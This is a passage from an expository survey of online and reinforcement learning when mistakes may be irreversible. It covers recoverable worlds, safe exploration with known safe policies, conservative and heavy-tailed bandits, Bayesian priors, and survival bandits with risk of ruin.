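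The Strategic Experts Algorithm in de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* uses this fact, and works even when the number of rounds needed is unknown. In phase i, it picks an advisor at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the best record. It follows an advisor for one round the first time it picks that advisor, two rounds the second time, and so on, so an advisor picked 100 times has been followed for 5,050 rounds. An advisor's record includes only the rewards earned while the learner was following it.

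The algorithm's long-run average reward is at least that of the best advisor if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the average reward from following any one advisor settles at the same value regardless of what happened before. De Farias and Megiddo use an example to show why some such condition is necessary. In matching pennies, the opponent secretly fixes a sequence of heads and tails, say 20 long. If the learner's first 20 moves match it exactly, the opponent plays tails forever and is easy to beat. Otherwise the opponent plays at random forever. One advisor recommends the right sequence, but the learner cannot know which advisor that is, and it gets only one attempt.

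In their second paper, de Farias and Megiddo accept that some fatal mistakes are unavoidable and weaken the benchmark. They define an advisor's value as the average reward it can secure after any history of play. The algorithm achieves the value of the best advisor. But if a single bad move can lead to hell, even the best advisor's value is only the average reward available in hell, so the guarantee no longer helps.

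Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, add a rate of convergence and allow infinitely many advisors, including every computable strategy. Their learner also follows advisors for increasingly long periods, but the growth is very slow. In the version they analyse, the t-th period lasts t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so periods reach two rounds only at the 65,536th and three at about the 43 millionth. After T rounds, average regret is at most a constant times T^(−1/10). Ignoring the constant, this bound takes 10^20 rounds to fall to 0.01. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent to nearly −1/3, but with a larger constant, and they concede that their bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small sets of advisors.

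Their regret still compares advisors on the events that actually occurred. This comparison matches what the best advisor would have achieved alone only in worlds that allow recovery, such as those where that advisor can steer the world into an ideal course within a fixed number of rounds. They give an example in which recovery is possible but slow. A learner that curses goes to hell, and if it is there in round t, it can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. In round 10,000 their learner still explores about one round in ten, so it has practically no chance of praying 10,000 times in a row, and it eventually stays in hell for good.

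### How quickly a world must forgive

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) ask how far an agent must be able to recover from mistakes for learning to succeed. They do not assume a Markov decision process, so what happens next may depend on the world's entire history. They call a world recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward.

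This condition is too weak to guarantee full success. For any countable class of recoverable worlds (one whose members can be numbered one by one), some learner gets arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but it may fall far below that average in between.

Ryabko and Hutter require the world to be "value-stable" so that the average settles at the best value. If one person acts optimally from the start and another makes k bad moves and then learns the truth, the second may fall behind the first in later rounds by only a small amount relative to k. After 10,000 bad moves, a further loss of 100 would be acceptable, but a loss of 5,000 would not be if it kept growing in proportion to k. Their main theorem is that for any countable class of value-stable worlds, a single learner achieves the best possible long-run average in every world in the class.

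A corridor of rooms shows the difference between recoverable and value-stable worlds. Only the first room gives a reward, and each step forward takes the learner one room further from it. If the learner has walked 1,000 rooms and can go back only one room at a time, it needs another 1,000 rounds to return. This world is recoverable but not value-stable. If a single action takes the learner back to the first room, the world is value-stable. Every finite communicating world is also value-stable, because returning takes at most D rounds on average, however long the learner was away.

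Ryabko and Hutter also prove that the speed requirement cannot be dropped. In their counterexample, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b always gives 0 in the plain version of the world. In the other versions b gives 2, but only after the learner has taken a at least s times and then taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. The learner does not know s, or whether b ever gives a reward. After taking a 1,000 times, it has to give up more than 1,000 rounds of reward to test b once, which cuts its average to about 1/2 if it is in the plain world. A learner that keeps testing goes through this repeatedly, while one that stops may miss a reward of 2 per round forever. The right policy is still available after any mistake, but finding it means giving up as much reward as the learner has earned so far.

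These theorems cover far more worlds than UCRL2 does, but they give no rate, and Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable. For worlds where errors cannot be made up for, Ryabko and Hutter propose a weaker target, the average reward still achievable after the worst possible history. That average is zero in the heaven-and-hell example.

### Infinitely many states

UCRL2's bound also grows with the number of states, which is a problem for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the world is smooth, meaning that an action has similar rewards and consequences in nearby states. They divide the range of states into small cells, pool the observations within each cell and proceed optimistically as UCRL2 does. Smaller cells make the pooled estimates more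 accurate in principle but leave fewer observations in each. For one continuous quantity and a million rounds, the recommended number of cells is about 32.

If d numbers describe a state, regret over T rounds grows as T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret therefore falls as T^(−1/4) for d = 1, but only as T^(−1/22) for d = 10. Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds for d = 1 and 10^22 for d = 10. The learner learns in one continuous session, without resets.

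Because smoothness alone would not be enough, Ortner and Ryabko also assume that the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, which rules out traps that lower it. Their bound grows with the largest lasting advantage that one starting state can have over another, which has the same role as the diameter.

### Crashes, and training where errors are cheap

Plaut and colleagues object that some errors clearly violate the premise. A robotic vehicle that has crashed cannot make up for it, however well it drives afterwards. If the crash destroys the learner, no policy can return it to its earlier states, so the diameter is infinite.

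A fatal crash can be a problem even when the theorems apply. The manufacturer may send out another car the next day, and the fleet's average reward recovers, but the death is permanent. If losses are capped at 1 and a death is scored as 1, the death counts as one bad round among millions, so the guarantee is correct but leaves out the harm that matters most.

Defenders of the assumption can reply that the learner can make its mistakes in a simulator or a closed laboratory instead of on real roads. A crash there does little harm, and the operators can reset the learner afterward, so the assumption holds by design. The huge numbers of rounds in the bounds are also less of an obstacle in a simulator, since a simulated car can drive day and night. Once the learner has found a good policy, its owners can use that policy and forbid further experiments.

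Plaut and colleagues accept that this kind of training is possible but doubt that it is enough. They argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet situations in use that its training did not contain, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. The regret bounds don't cover these situations, because they apply to the world in which the learner trained. If the learner keeps exploring optimistically, it will favor unfamiliar actions in situations where an error may be permanent. If it has stopped learning, it will follow a policy that nobody has tested in those situations. Smoothness protects the learner somewhat, but only in situations close to those it has already met.

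The reply is therefore convincing for a chess program, whose training games follow the same rules as its real ones, but much less convincing for a self-driving car or a system that does biological research. It also replaces the assumption that errors during use are recoverable with the assumption that the learner knows which actions are safe before anyone relies on it.

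## The case for relying on what is known beforehand

For many dangerous tasks, people already know at least one safe way to act. Doctors have a standard treatment, and power plant operators know settings that have worked for years. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) remark in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that in practice there is often a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no rule. A learner can start from such a policy and move away from it cautiously. The methods below are ordered by how much prior knowledge they need, from a complete safe policy down to a set of initial beliefs.

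### A limit and a policy that respects it

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a fixed limit. The learner is given the limit, but not the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. It is also given one policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by some margin.

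*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this setting that is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, because it raises its estimates of both by a margin of error that shrinks with experience. It follows the known safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is well below the limit. After that, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Regret against the best policy within the limit grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

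Stradi and colleagues extend this to losses chosen by an opponent. Before each episode, their algorithm tosses a weighted coin to decide between the known safe policy and an untested one. If α is the limit, β the cost of the safe policy and w the pessimistic estimate for the untested one, then whenever w exceeds α,

probability of using the safe policy = (w − α) / (w − β)

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 20 steps and may spend an average of at most 10 of them in a pedestrian zone. Its known route spends 6 steps there. On the first trip the robot has no information about any other route, so it assumes the worst, 20 steps, and takes the known route with probability 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Once it can rule out the new route spending more than 14 steps in the zone, that probability falls to a half, and once it can rule out more than 10, it no longer needs the known route. A known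 route closer to the limit would leave less room to explore, and if it spent 9.9 steps in the zone, the robot could try another route on its first trip with a probability of only about 1 per cent.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces the regret caused by a small margin. It first looks for a policy with a larger margin, without exceeding the limit, and then uses that policy as its safe policy. Let d be the margin of the policy it starts with and ρ the largest margin any policy has. Regret over T episodes is then of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), and Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 2,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the same case, the original analysis of the coin-tossing algorithm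 gives 10 million, and an improved analysis by Zuo and Stradi gives 100,000.

Stradi and colleagues cite a proof by Bernasconi and others that without a safe policy known beforehand, no learner can respect the limit from the start and also have no regret, even in a simple bandit problem. If a strictly safe policy exists but the learner has to find it, the total violation can still stay below a constant, however long the task lasts. That may be good enough for an advertiser who overspends a little in the first week, but it doesn't help if the first violation is fatal.

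Even with a known policy, these guarantees concern expected cost. If the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips, a policy that crashes at exactly that rate stays within the limit in every episode and still causes about 1,000 crashes in a million trips. The designers cannot set the limit to zero, because costs are never negative and no policy could then be strictly below it. The method still relies on resets, because the robot starts every episode from the same point.

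### A default action and a budget

A company that wants to experiment with its website usually doesn't have a tested policy for every situation, but it has its present design. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a manager who wants to use a bandit algorithm but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of current revenue at any point. The present design is the default action, with a known average reward μ₀. If α is the share the company can afford to lose, the algorithm's total expected reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, for every t.

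The learner keeps a budget equal to the amount by which it exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each round with the default action adds 0.05 to the budget, and trying a worthless design subtracts 0.45, so the learner has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. In every round, the Conservative UCB algorithm computes which action ordinary UCB would choose. It takes that action if the budget would not fall below zero even on a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise plays the default.

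Conservative UCB's caution adds only a term of order K/(αμ₀) to the regret of ordinary UCB, where K is the number of alternatives. Saving up a large enough budget at the start and then running UCB freely would instead multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. With four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary UCB has a regret of 200, Conservative UCB 280, and the save-first strategy 4,000. Wu and colleagues prove that the extra term is unavoidable, even for a learner that must meet the minimum only at the end. In their simulations with α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB. If an opponent chooses the rewards, their bound for the extra term rises to order K/(αμ₀)², or 1,600 in the example, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

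*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) later replaced the single default action with a company's existing strategy, which may recommend different actions in different situations. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applied the minimum to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their expected values.

But a budget of this kind lets past success offset later harm. After 10,000 rounds with the default action, the learner in the example has built up a surplus of 500, which it may use up on more than a thousand worthless rounds in a row. As Stradi and colleagues also point out, a car cannot offset a crash the way a company offsets losses against profits. Since this is a bandit problem, the default action also stays available and is as rewarding as before, whatever the learner has tried.

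### From one safe setting to the next

Sometimes every single trial has to be safe, as when a therapist adjusts the electrical stimulation of a patient with a spinal cord injury. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the learner knows at least one safe setting and that similar settings have similar effects. More exactly, the learner knows a number L such that safety never changes by more than L per unit of distance between settings. If f(x′) is the measured safety of one setting and h is the minimum acceptable level, then another setting x is certainly safe if

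f(x′) − L × distance(x′, x) ≥ h

For example, suppose the known setting has a safety of 0.9, the limit is 0.6 and the slope is at most 0.5. The safety can fall by 0.3 before it reaches the limit, which takes at least 0.6 units, so every setting up to 0.6 units away is safe. The learner can then try the setting at that distance. If its safety is 0.8, settings up to 0.4 units further on are also safe. If it is exactly 0.6, the learner can go no further in that direction. Measurement error shrinks these steps. If the first measurement could be wrong by 0.1, only settings up to 0.4 units away are certain to be safe.

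Sui and colleagues' algorithm, SafeOpt, repeats this with noisy measurements. In each round it picks out the certified settings that might be the best or might help to certify new ones, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. They prove that with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting nearly as good as any it can safely reach.

If a much better therapy lies beyond a range of harmful ones, neither SafeOpt nor any other learner with the same knowledge will ever find it. The guarantee also depends entirely on L. If the true slope in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the setting 0.6 units away could have a safety of only 0.3. The learner cannot safely check L for itself, because it would have to try settings that might be harmful.

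SafeOpt can return to any earlier setting at once, but a robot has to travel and may be unable to get back. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore add two requirements to the slope rule. The learner enters a new state only if it can reach that state from those already certified and can return from it through safe states. With high probability, their algorithm, SafeMDP, never takes an unsafe step and explores every state that meets all three conditions. This guarantee requires the learner to know in advance where each action leads, so that only the safety of the states is unknown.

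Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, where a rover could not climb slopes above 30 degrees or leave one crater once inside. SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version that checked slopes but not whether the rover could get back out soon got stuck, and one that planned a way back but ignored slopes eventually attempted an unsafe move. The successful run used much narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, because the full margins make the rover overcautious. The test therefore supports the method, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

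### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had already defined safety solely as the ability to return to a home state. They observe that a novice flying a model helicopter at first stays low enough to land safely by shutting it down. Their learner does not know where its actions lead, but it has a probability for each possible world. Suppose someone recalls the learner at a random moment. A policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the learner home with probability at least δ.

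The same return policy must work across the worlds the learner considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel show why with two equally likely worlds. In one, the only way back goes through state U, and in the other it goes through state L. The learner can be certain that a way back exists without knowing which state it goes through. They also show that a list of safe states is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A rickety bridge may be acceptable for a single crossing but not for daily use, so safety depends on the whole policy.

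Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but some δ-safe policies fail, so the learner may explore less than it safely could.

Their test area on Mars was larger, two kilometres by one, and the simulated rover had a rough map from satellite images. Its score was the amount of uncertainty about the terrain that it removed in 15,000 steps. An ordinary explorer with no safety requirement scored 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The rover scored 7,680 with δ = 0.98, 12,660 with δ = 0.90 and 35,975 with δ = 0.70. Complete safety, with δ = 1, was impossible. Some caution therefore helps a learner to learn more in a world with traps, but these scores do not account for the harm of losing a rover, and δ = 0.70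 allows up to a 30 per cent chance that the rover cannot get home.

Being able to return home also protects only the learner. A robot that knocks over a vase can still return to its charging station, and a car that injures someone may be able to drive back to the garage. To count such harm, the designers would have to define "home" as the earlier state of everything around the machine, which neither machine can restore.

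### Learning what cannot be undone

If nobody can list the irreversible actions beforehand, a learner might be able to identify them from its own experience. This is hard because, as Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains, judging whether an action can be undone takes a working knowledge of physics, which learners normally lack. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) present a method that needs neither this knowledge nor human labels. They train a classifier to tell which of two observations from a record of past behaviour came first. A vase is always intact before it is in pieces, whereas a door could be open first or closed first. The intuition is that events that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible step between them. The learner can use the resulting estimate of reversibility when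 it explores or when it chooses actions. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses its own reversibility classifier to recognise when a robot is stuck and needs a person's help.

The order of events is only indirect evidence that a change cannot be undone. If a robot always sweeps the kitchen before the hall, its records will show a fixed order even though it could go back. A more serious problem is that the classifier learns from events that have already happened. It can recognise a broken vase after seeing others break, but it has little basis for predicting the first accident of a new kind. It is therefore most useful where the learner can train on a simulator or on records of other machines' accidents.

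*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method on other grounds. The classifier compares only observations that are close together in time, so it may miss a long route back, and a single threshold for rejecting actions does not suit all parts of a varied environment. The paper proposes instead to estimate directly, during learning, how often the learner returns within a chosen number of steps, and to roll it back after a bad move. Rolling back is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it is possible only if the error was recoverable in the first place. Researchers have also begun to measure the problem itself. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how reversible its tasks are to find where learning without resets fails.

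### Trusting the prior

A Bayesian can object that these safety rules are unnecessary. On this view, the learner should maximise expected reward under its prior, as AIXI does, and treat a trap like any other large loss, weighted by its probability.

Adding two options to Kosoy's two mirrored worlds shows how this works. As before, one of the actions a and b earns 1 per round and the other leads to a trap, but a third action, c, always earns 0.6. The learner can also spend the first 100 of its 10,000 rounds on an inspection that earns nothing and reveals which world it is in. If it is 95 per cent confident that a is safe, it expects 9,500 from a, 6,000 from c and 9,900 from inspecting first, so it inspects. At 99.5 per cent, it expects 9,950 from a, so it takes a without inspecting. If no inspection is possible and the learner is only 55 per cent confident, it chooses c.

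A learner that follows the policy with the best expected outcome under its prior beliefs does not need a regret guarantee, because by definition no other policy does better under those beliefs. Regret compares the learner with someone who knew the true world from the start, and the impossibility results show only that no learner can match that person in every world.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it makes everything depend on the prior. Leike and Hutter show how badly this can turn out with dogmatic priors, which keep a learner on its first policy because it expects a trap if it deviates. In one of their examples, the learner earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If its first policy gets every third bit right, the learner keeps that policy and earns a third of the possible reward, though it could get half by guessing at random. In a bandit problem, it can get stuck on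 any arm that gives a positive reward. They prove that for every computable policy there is a prior under which AIXI does almost exactly as well, or as badly, as that policy in every environment. Calling a learner Bayes-optimal therefore tells us very little about how it will behave unless we know its prior.

Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior is difficult to rule out by a formal test, although they call theirs unnatural and one could object that nobody would choose it. AIXI's prior favours worlds that a short computer program can describe, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. One possible test accepts only languages that short programs can translate into a standard language and back. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.1, one of the two translations takes only four bits, and the length of the other depends mainly on how complicated the policy is,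 so a simple dogma such as "do nothing" could pass. The prior is unreasonable because we know that the world does not punish every deviation, and a learner must have this knowledge beforehand to benefit from it.

Leike and Hutter mention one important class of worlds in which the prior matters much less, namely Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable. These worlds have no traps, and a Bayesian learner that looks ever further ahead eventually acts optimally in them. Where traps exist, the learner has no comparable protection against a bad prior.

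One could make the learner explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. This prevents it from getting stuck in a dogma, but it brings back the danger of experiments. In the example, a Thompson sampler with 95 per cent confidence in a would take a with probability 0.95 and b with probability 0.05. It would never inspect, because in either imagined world it already knows which action is safe. By its own beliefs, it would fall into the trap with probability 9.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for taking a and zero for inspecting first.

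## The case for limiting losses and counting the risk of ruin

Investors, insurers and the organisers of drug trials rarely know a policy that is certain to be safe, and few of them would trust their initial beliefs alone to keep them safe. They ask how much loss they can tolerate. Designers of a learning model can include this question by assuming a limit on how large losses are or how often large ones occur, or by giving the learner a budget and ending the process for good when it runs out.

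Neither approach requires every mistake to be reversible or a list of safe actions, but in both, someone must measure every harm in the same units as the gains. This is easy for financial losses and much harder for injuries.

### Losses without a fixed limit

The Hedge bound on total regret grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Average regret still goes to zero if that loss rises during the task, as long as it rises more slowly than √T, where T is the number of rounds. For example, if losses can reach T^(1/4), the bound with ten advisors is about 0.11 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. If losses can reach √T, the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero.

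*Hannan Consistency in On-Line Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses* (Allenberg, Auer and colleagues, 2006) replaces the limit on single losses with a limit on the average squared loss. As V'yugin (2010) restates it in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses*, this average over T rounds must stay below cT^a, for constants c and a, with a between 0 and 1. This allows a few very large losses if there are enough small ones between them. With c = 1 and a = 1/2, for example, 10,000 rounds can include one loss of 1,000 if the others are close to zero. With a = 1, they could include a loss of 10,000, and the guarantee would fail.

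V'yugin compares regret with the "volume" of the game, the sum of each round's largest loss so far. His algorithm's regret shrinks toward zero as a share of the volume if each new loss does too. Losses that grow as the square of the round number meet this condition, even though they have no limit. Losses that double every round do not, because each is about as large as all the earlier ones together.

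He also proves that some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose there are two advisors. In each round, the opponent assigns a loss of 40 times the volume so far to the advisor the learner is more likely to follow, and no loss to the other. The learner's expected loss in this round is at least 20 times the earlier volume, while the other advisor's total loss is at most the earlier volume. The regret is therefore at least 19/41 of the new volume, or about 46 per cent, however well the learner did before, and the opponent can repeat this forever.

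### Rare but enormous losses

When losses come from fixed probability distributions, researchers can assume a limit on how often large ones occur. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) assumes that the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most some number u, where X is the payoff of an action and ε is greater than 0 and at most 1. For ε = 1, the variance is finite. Smaller values of ε allow heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme payoffs. If u = 1, the probability of a loss of 1,000 or more in a given round is at most one in a million for ε = 1, about one in 32,000 for ε = 1/2, and about one in 2,000 for ε = 0.1.

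A plain average is unreliable for such payoffs because one extreme observation can outweigh hundreds of normal ones. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) shows that a version of UCRL2 that relies on plain averages ends up exploring at random. Bubeck and colleagues use estimates that are less sensitive to extreme values. One of these, the median of means, divides the observations into blocks, averages each block and takes the middle average. With nine blocks, one extreme payoff distorts only one of the nine averages.

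With such estimates, if the variance is finite, a version of UCB has regret of the same order as it would if payoffs had a fixed limit. With heavier tails, learning takes longer. If the average payoffs of two actions differ by Δ, the regret grows as (1/Δ)^(1/ε) times the logarithm of the number of rounds. For Δ = 0.1, the first factor is 10 for ε = 1, 100 for ε = 1/2 and 10 billion for ε = 0.1.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable by using two actions that nearly always give zero reward. For Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1/2, one action gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8 per cent, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.4 per cent. The learner waits more than a hundred rounds on average for a single nonzero reward, and needs many of them to tell the actions apart.

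Their learner has to know ε and a limit such as u beforehand, but a learner that sees every advisor's loss does not. For that case, Shibukawa and Ito's *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) presents an algorithm that achieves the best possible rate without knowing either number. For ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and u = 1, ignoring constants, this rate gives a regret of about 150 for ε = 1, 610 for ε = 1/2 and 4,700 for ε = 0.1. Adjusting only to the largest loss seen so far can be much worse. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) shows that the largest loss, which many bounds include as a seemingly minor term, can grow as √(NT) even when the variance is small. With N = 1,000 advisors and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,200, compared with about 260 for the paper's own algorithms.

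Shibukawa and Ito cite a proof by Genalti and others that no learner that sees only the results of its own actions can do as well without knowing both numbers, unless it makes further assumptions. This gap is serious where safety matters, because a learner can infer little from experience about losses that have not happened yet. After 10,000 rounds without a loss of 1,000, such a loss could easily still have a probability of one in 10,000 per round, which is a hundred times what a variance limit of 1 allows.

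### A budget that can run out

All these results assume that the learner can absorb a large loss and carry on, which a gambler with five coins cannot do. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a learner that starts with a budget B. In each round it chooses one of K actions, or arms, which adds a payoff between −1 and 1 to the budget. If the budget falls to zero or below, the learner is ruined and gets nothing more. Their main example is a drug trial that stops when the treatments' net harm reaches a threshold, which an ethics committee might set. Another example is an investor who runs out of money.

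Consider an arm that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. It earns 0.2 a round on average, but a learner that starts with a single coin may lose it at once. Let r be the probability that the learner ever falls one coin below its present budget. It does so immediately with probability 0.4. Otherwise it is one coin up, and has to fall by one coin twice, so

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

The probability of ever falling by one coin is the smaller solution, r = 2/3. To lose five coins, the learner has to fall by one coin five times, so the probability of ruin is (2/3)^5, or about 13 per cent. With ten coins it is (2/3)^10, or about 2 per cent. In general, if an arm pays +1 with probability p and −1 with probability q, the probability of ruin with a budget of B coins is (q/p)^B when q is less than p, and 1 otherwise.

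Most of the risk of ruin comes early. After 100 rounds, a surviving learner typically has about 25 coins, and its remaining risk of ruin is about one in 25,000. But a learner ruined early loses everything it would have earned later. A learner that starts with five coins therefore loses about 13 per cent of its potential earnings on average, however long the task lasts.

The arm with the highest average payoff may not be the safest. Suppose one arm pays +1 in 50 per cent of rounds and −1 in 40 per cent, while another pays +1 in 10 per cent and −1 in 5 per cent. The first averages 0.1 a round and the second only 0.05. But a learner that starts with nine coins and always plays the first arm has a 13 per cent chance of ruin, compared with 0.2 per cent if it always plays the second. A learner that knew these odds would start with the second arm and switch to the first once it had enough coins.

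### Why a single experiment is expensive

Riou and colleagues show in Proposition 6 that no-regret learning is impossible with a small budget. For any policy, there are arms on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

The proof considers only the first round. Any policy has at least one arm that it picks first with probability at most 1/K. If that arm is the best one, the policy probably starts with a worse arm, which makes it more likely to lose a coin in round 1. Having one coin fewer raises the risk of ruin by a fixed amount.

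For example, suppose a learner has five coins and two arms, one that wins 60 per cent of the time and one that wins half the time. If it always plays the better arm, its risk of ruin is 13.2 per cent. If it tries the other arm once and then plays the better arm forever, the risk is 14.3 per cent. Without a budget, that one trial would cost 0.2 coins on average. With a budget, it costs about 2,200 coins over a million rounds, because it raises the risk of losing all later winnings.

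There is an exception if one arm never loses. A learner with more than K − 1 coins can then drop each arm at its first loss and still have money left when it reaches the safe one. Riou and colleagues note that most of their applications have no such arm, so those applications cannot use the default action that Wu and colleagues' conservative bandits depend on.

### Playing safe first and exploring later

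Since no policy is best on all arms, Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal. This means that any other policy that does better on some arms does worse on others. They start with the probability of ruin. Imagine that the learner divides its budget among the arms and stops playing an arm when that arm's share is gone. It is ruined only if every arm uses up its share. If the payoffs are −1, 0 or 1, this happens with probability

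(q₁/p₁)^(B₁) × … × (q_K/p_K)^(B_K)

where B_k is the share of arm k, and the factor for an arm that does not win more often than it loses is 1. Their Theorem 10 shows that a policy can have a lower risk of ruin than this on some arms only if it has a higher risk on others.

Suppose the learner has ten coins and two arms, one winning 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, and does not know which is which. If it gives five coins to each arm, its risk of ruin is 13 per cent. Someone who knew the better arm would have a risk of 2 per cent, so the learner's ignorance adds 11 percentage points. If the learner gives eight coins to the first arm and two to the second, the risk is 4 per cent if the first arm is better, but 44 per cent if the second is. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice depends on the learner's prior beliefs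 about the arms.

Dividing the budget like this has a drawback. After a few unlucky rounds, the learner may drop the most profitable arm for good and spend the rest of the task on a poorer one. The algorithm EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE therefore gives dropped arms another chance once the learner can afford it:

1. The learner divides its budget B equally among the arms and uses UCB to choose among those whose share is not yet gone.
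2. When its budget exceeds nB², it starts again as if nB² were its initial budget, and every arm gets a new and much larger share.
3. It does the same at 2nB², 3nB² and so on.

With nine coins, three arms and n = 10, the algorithm first restarts at 810 coins and gives each arm a share of 270. Exploration then adds almost nothing to the risk of ruin. Riou and colleagues prove that the algorithm is Pareto-optimal in total earnings if n is the logarithm of T, which requires knowing T in advance. They conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal without this knowledge, because the best time to switch from the safest arm to the most profitable one depends on how many rounds remain.

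The simulations ran the algorithm on sets of three arms over 20,000 rounds. The table gives the share of simulations that ended in ruin. EXPLOIT-UCB is the version without restarts.

| Budget | Average payoffs of the arms | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.1 | 15% | 31% | 9% | 8% |
| 9 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.1 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% |
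| 30 | 0.08, 0.04, −0.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.01, 0.002, −0.1 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% |

Thompson sampling is theoretically optimal for this kind of bandit without a budget, but here it was ruined most often. It earned the most in the third row, where the budget was large enough to make ruin almost impossible. In the first row, EXPLOIT-UCB was rarely ruined but explored too little, so it earned about as little as Thompson sampling. Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, also found that Thompson sampling had a low survival rate, even with 1,280 coins, when only one of 128 arms won more often than it lost.

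The 52 per cent risk of ruin for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE in the table's second row does not fit the theory. The proven limit works out at about 40 per cent, and the difference is too large to be chance in 200 simulations. The simulated version may have explored earlier than the theory prescribes.

### Putting a price on ruin

In Riou and colleagues' model, ruin matters only because of the lost earnings. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, add a separate penalty. Their learner maximises

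expected gain − λ × probability of ruin

where λ is the price of ruin in units of reward. To estimate this quantity for an arm, the learner simulates 100 possible futures by drawing at random from the payoffs it has already received from that arm, and counts how many end in ruin.

They ran each policy 1,000 times with eight arms, 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5. Ordinary UCB survived in 19.5 per cent of the runs and had an average final budget of 0.81, counting ruined runs as zero. With λ = 0, their learner survived in 35 per cent and averaged 1.49, just by taking lost earnings into account. Making it more cautious, with λ = 100, increased survival to 74 per cent and the average final budget to 1.84. Raising λ to 1,000 increased survival by only one more percentage point and reduced the average budget to 1.74.

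UCB, the bolder policy, ruined four in five learners, so an average over survivors alone makes it look better than it is. Its survivors had about 4.1 on average, while the survivors with λ = 100 had only 2.5.

The simulated futures contain only payoffs that the learner has already received. If an arm has a rare fatal outcome that has not yet occurred, the learner estimates its probability as zero, whatever the value of λ.

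### Staking a share of one's wealth

The survival bandit fixes the size of the bets, but an investor can usually choose how much to stake, and can avoid ruin by staking less when he has less. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this gambler treats ruin as infinitely bad and never stakes everything on a bet he could lose.

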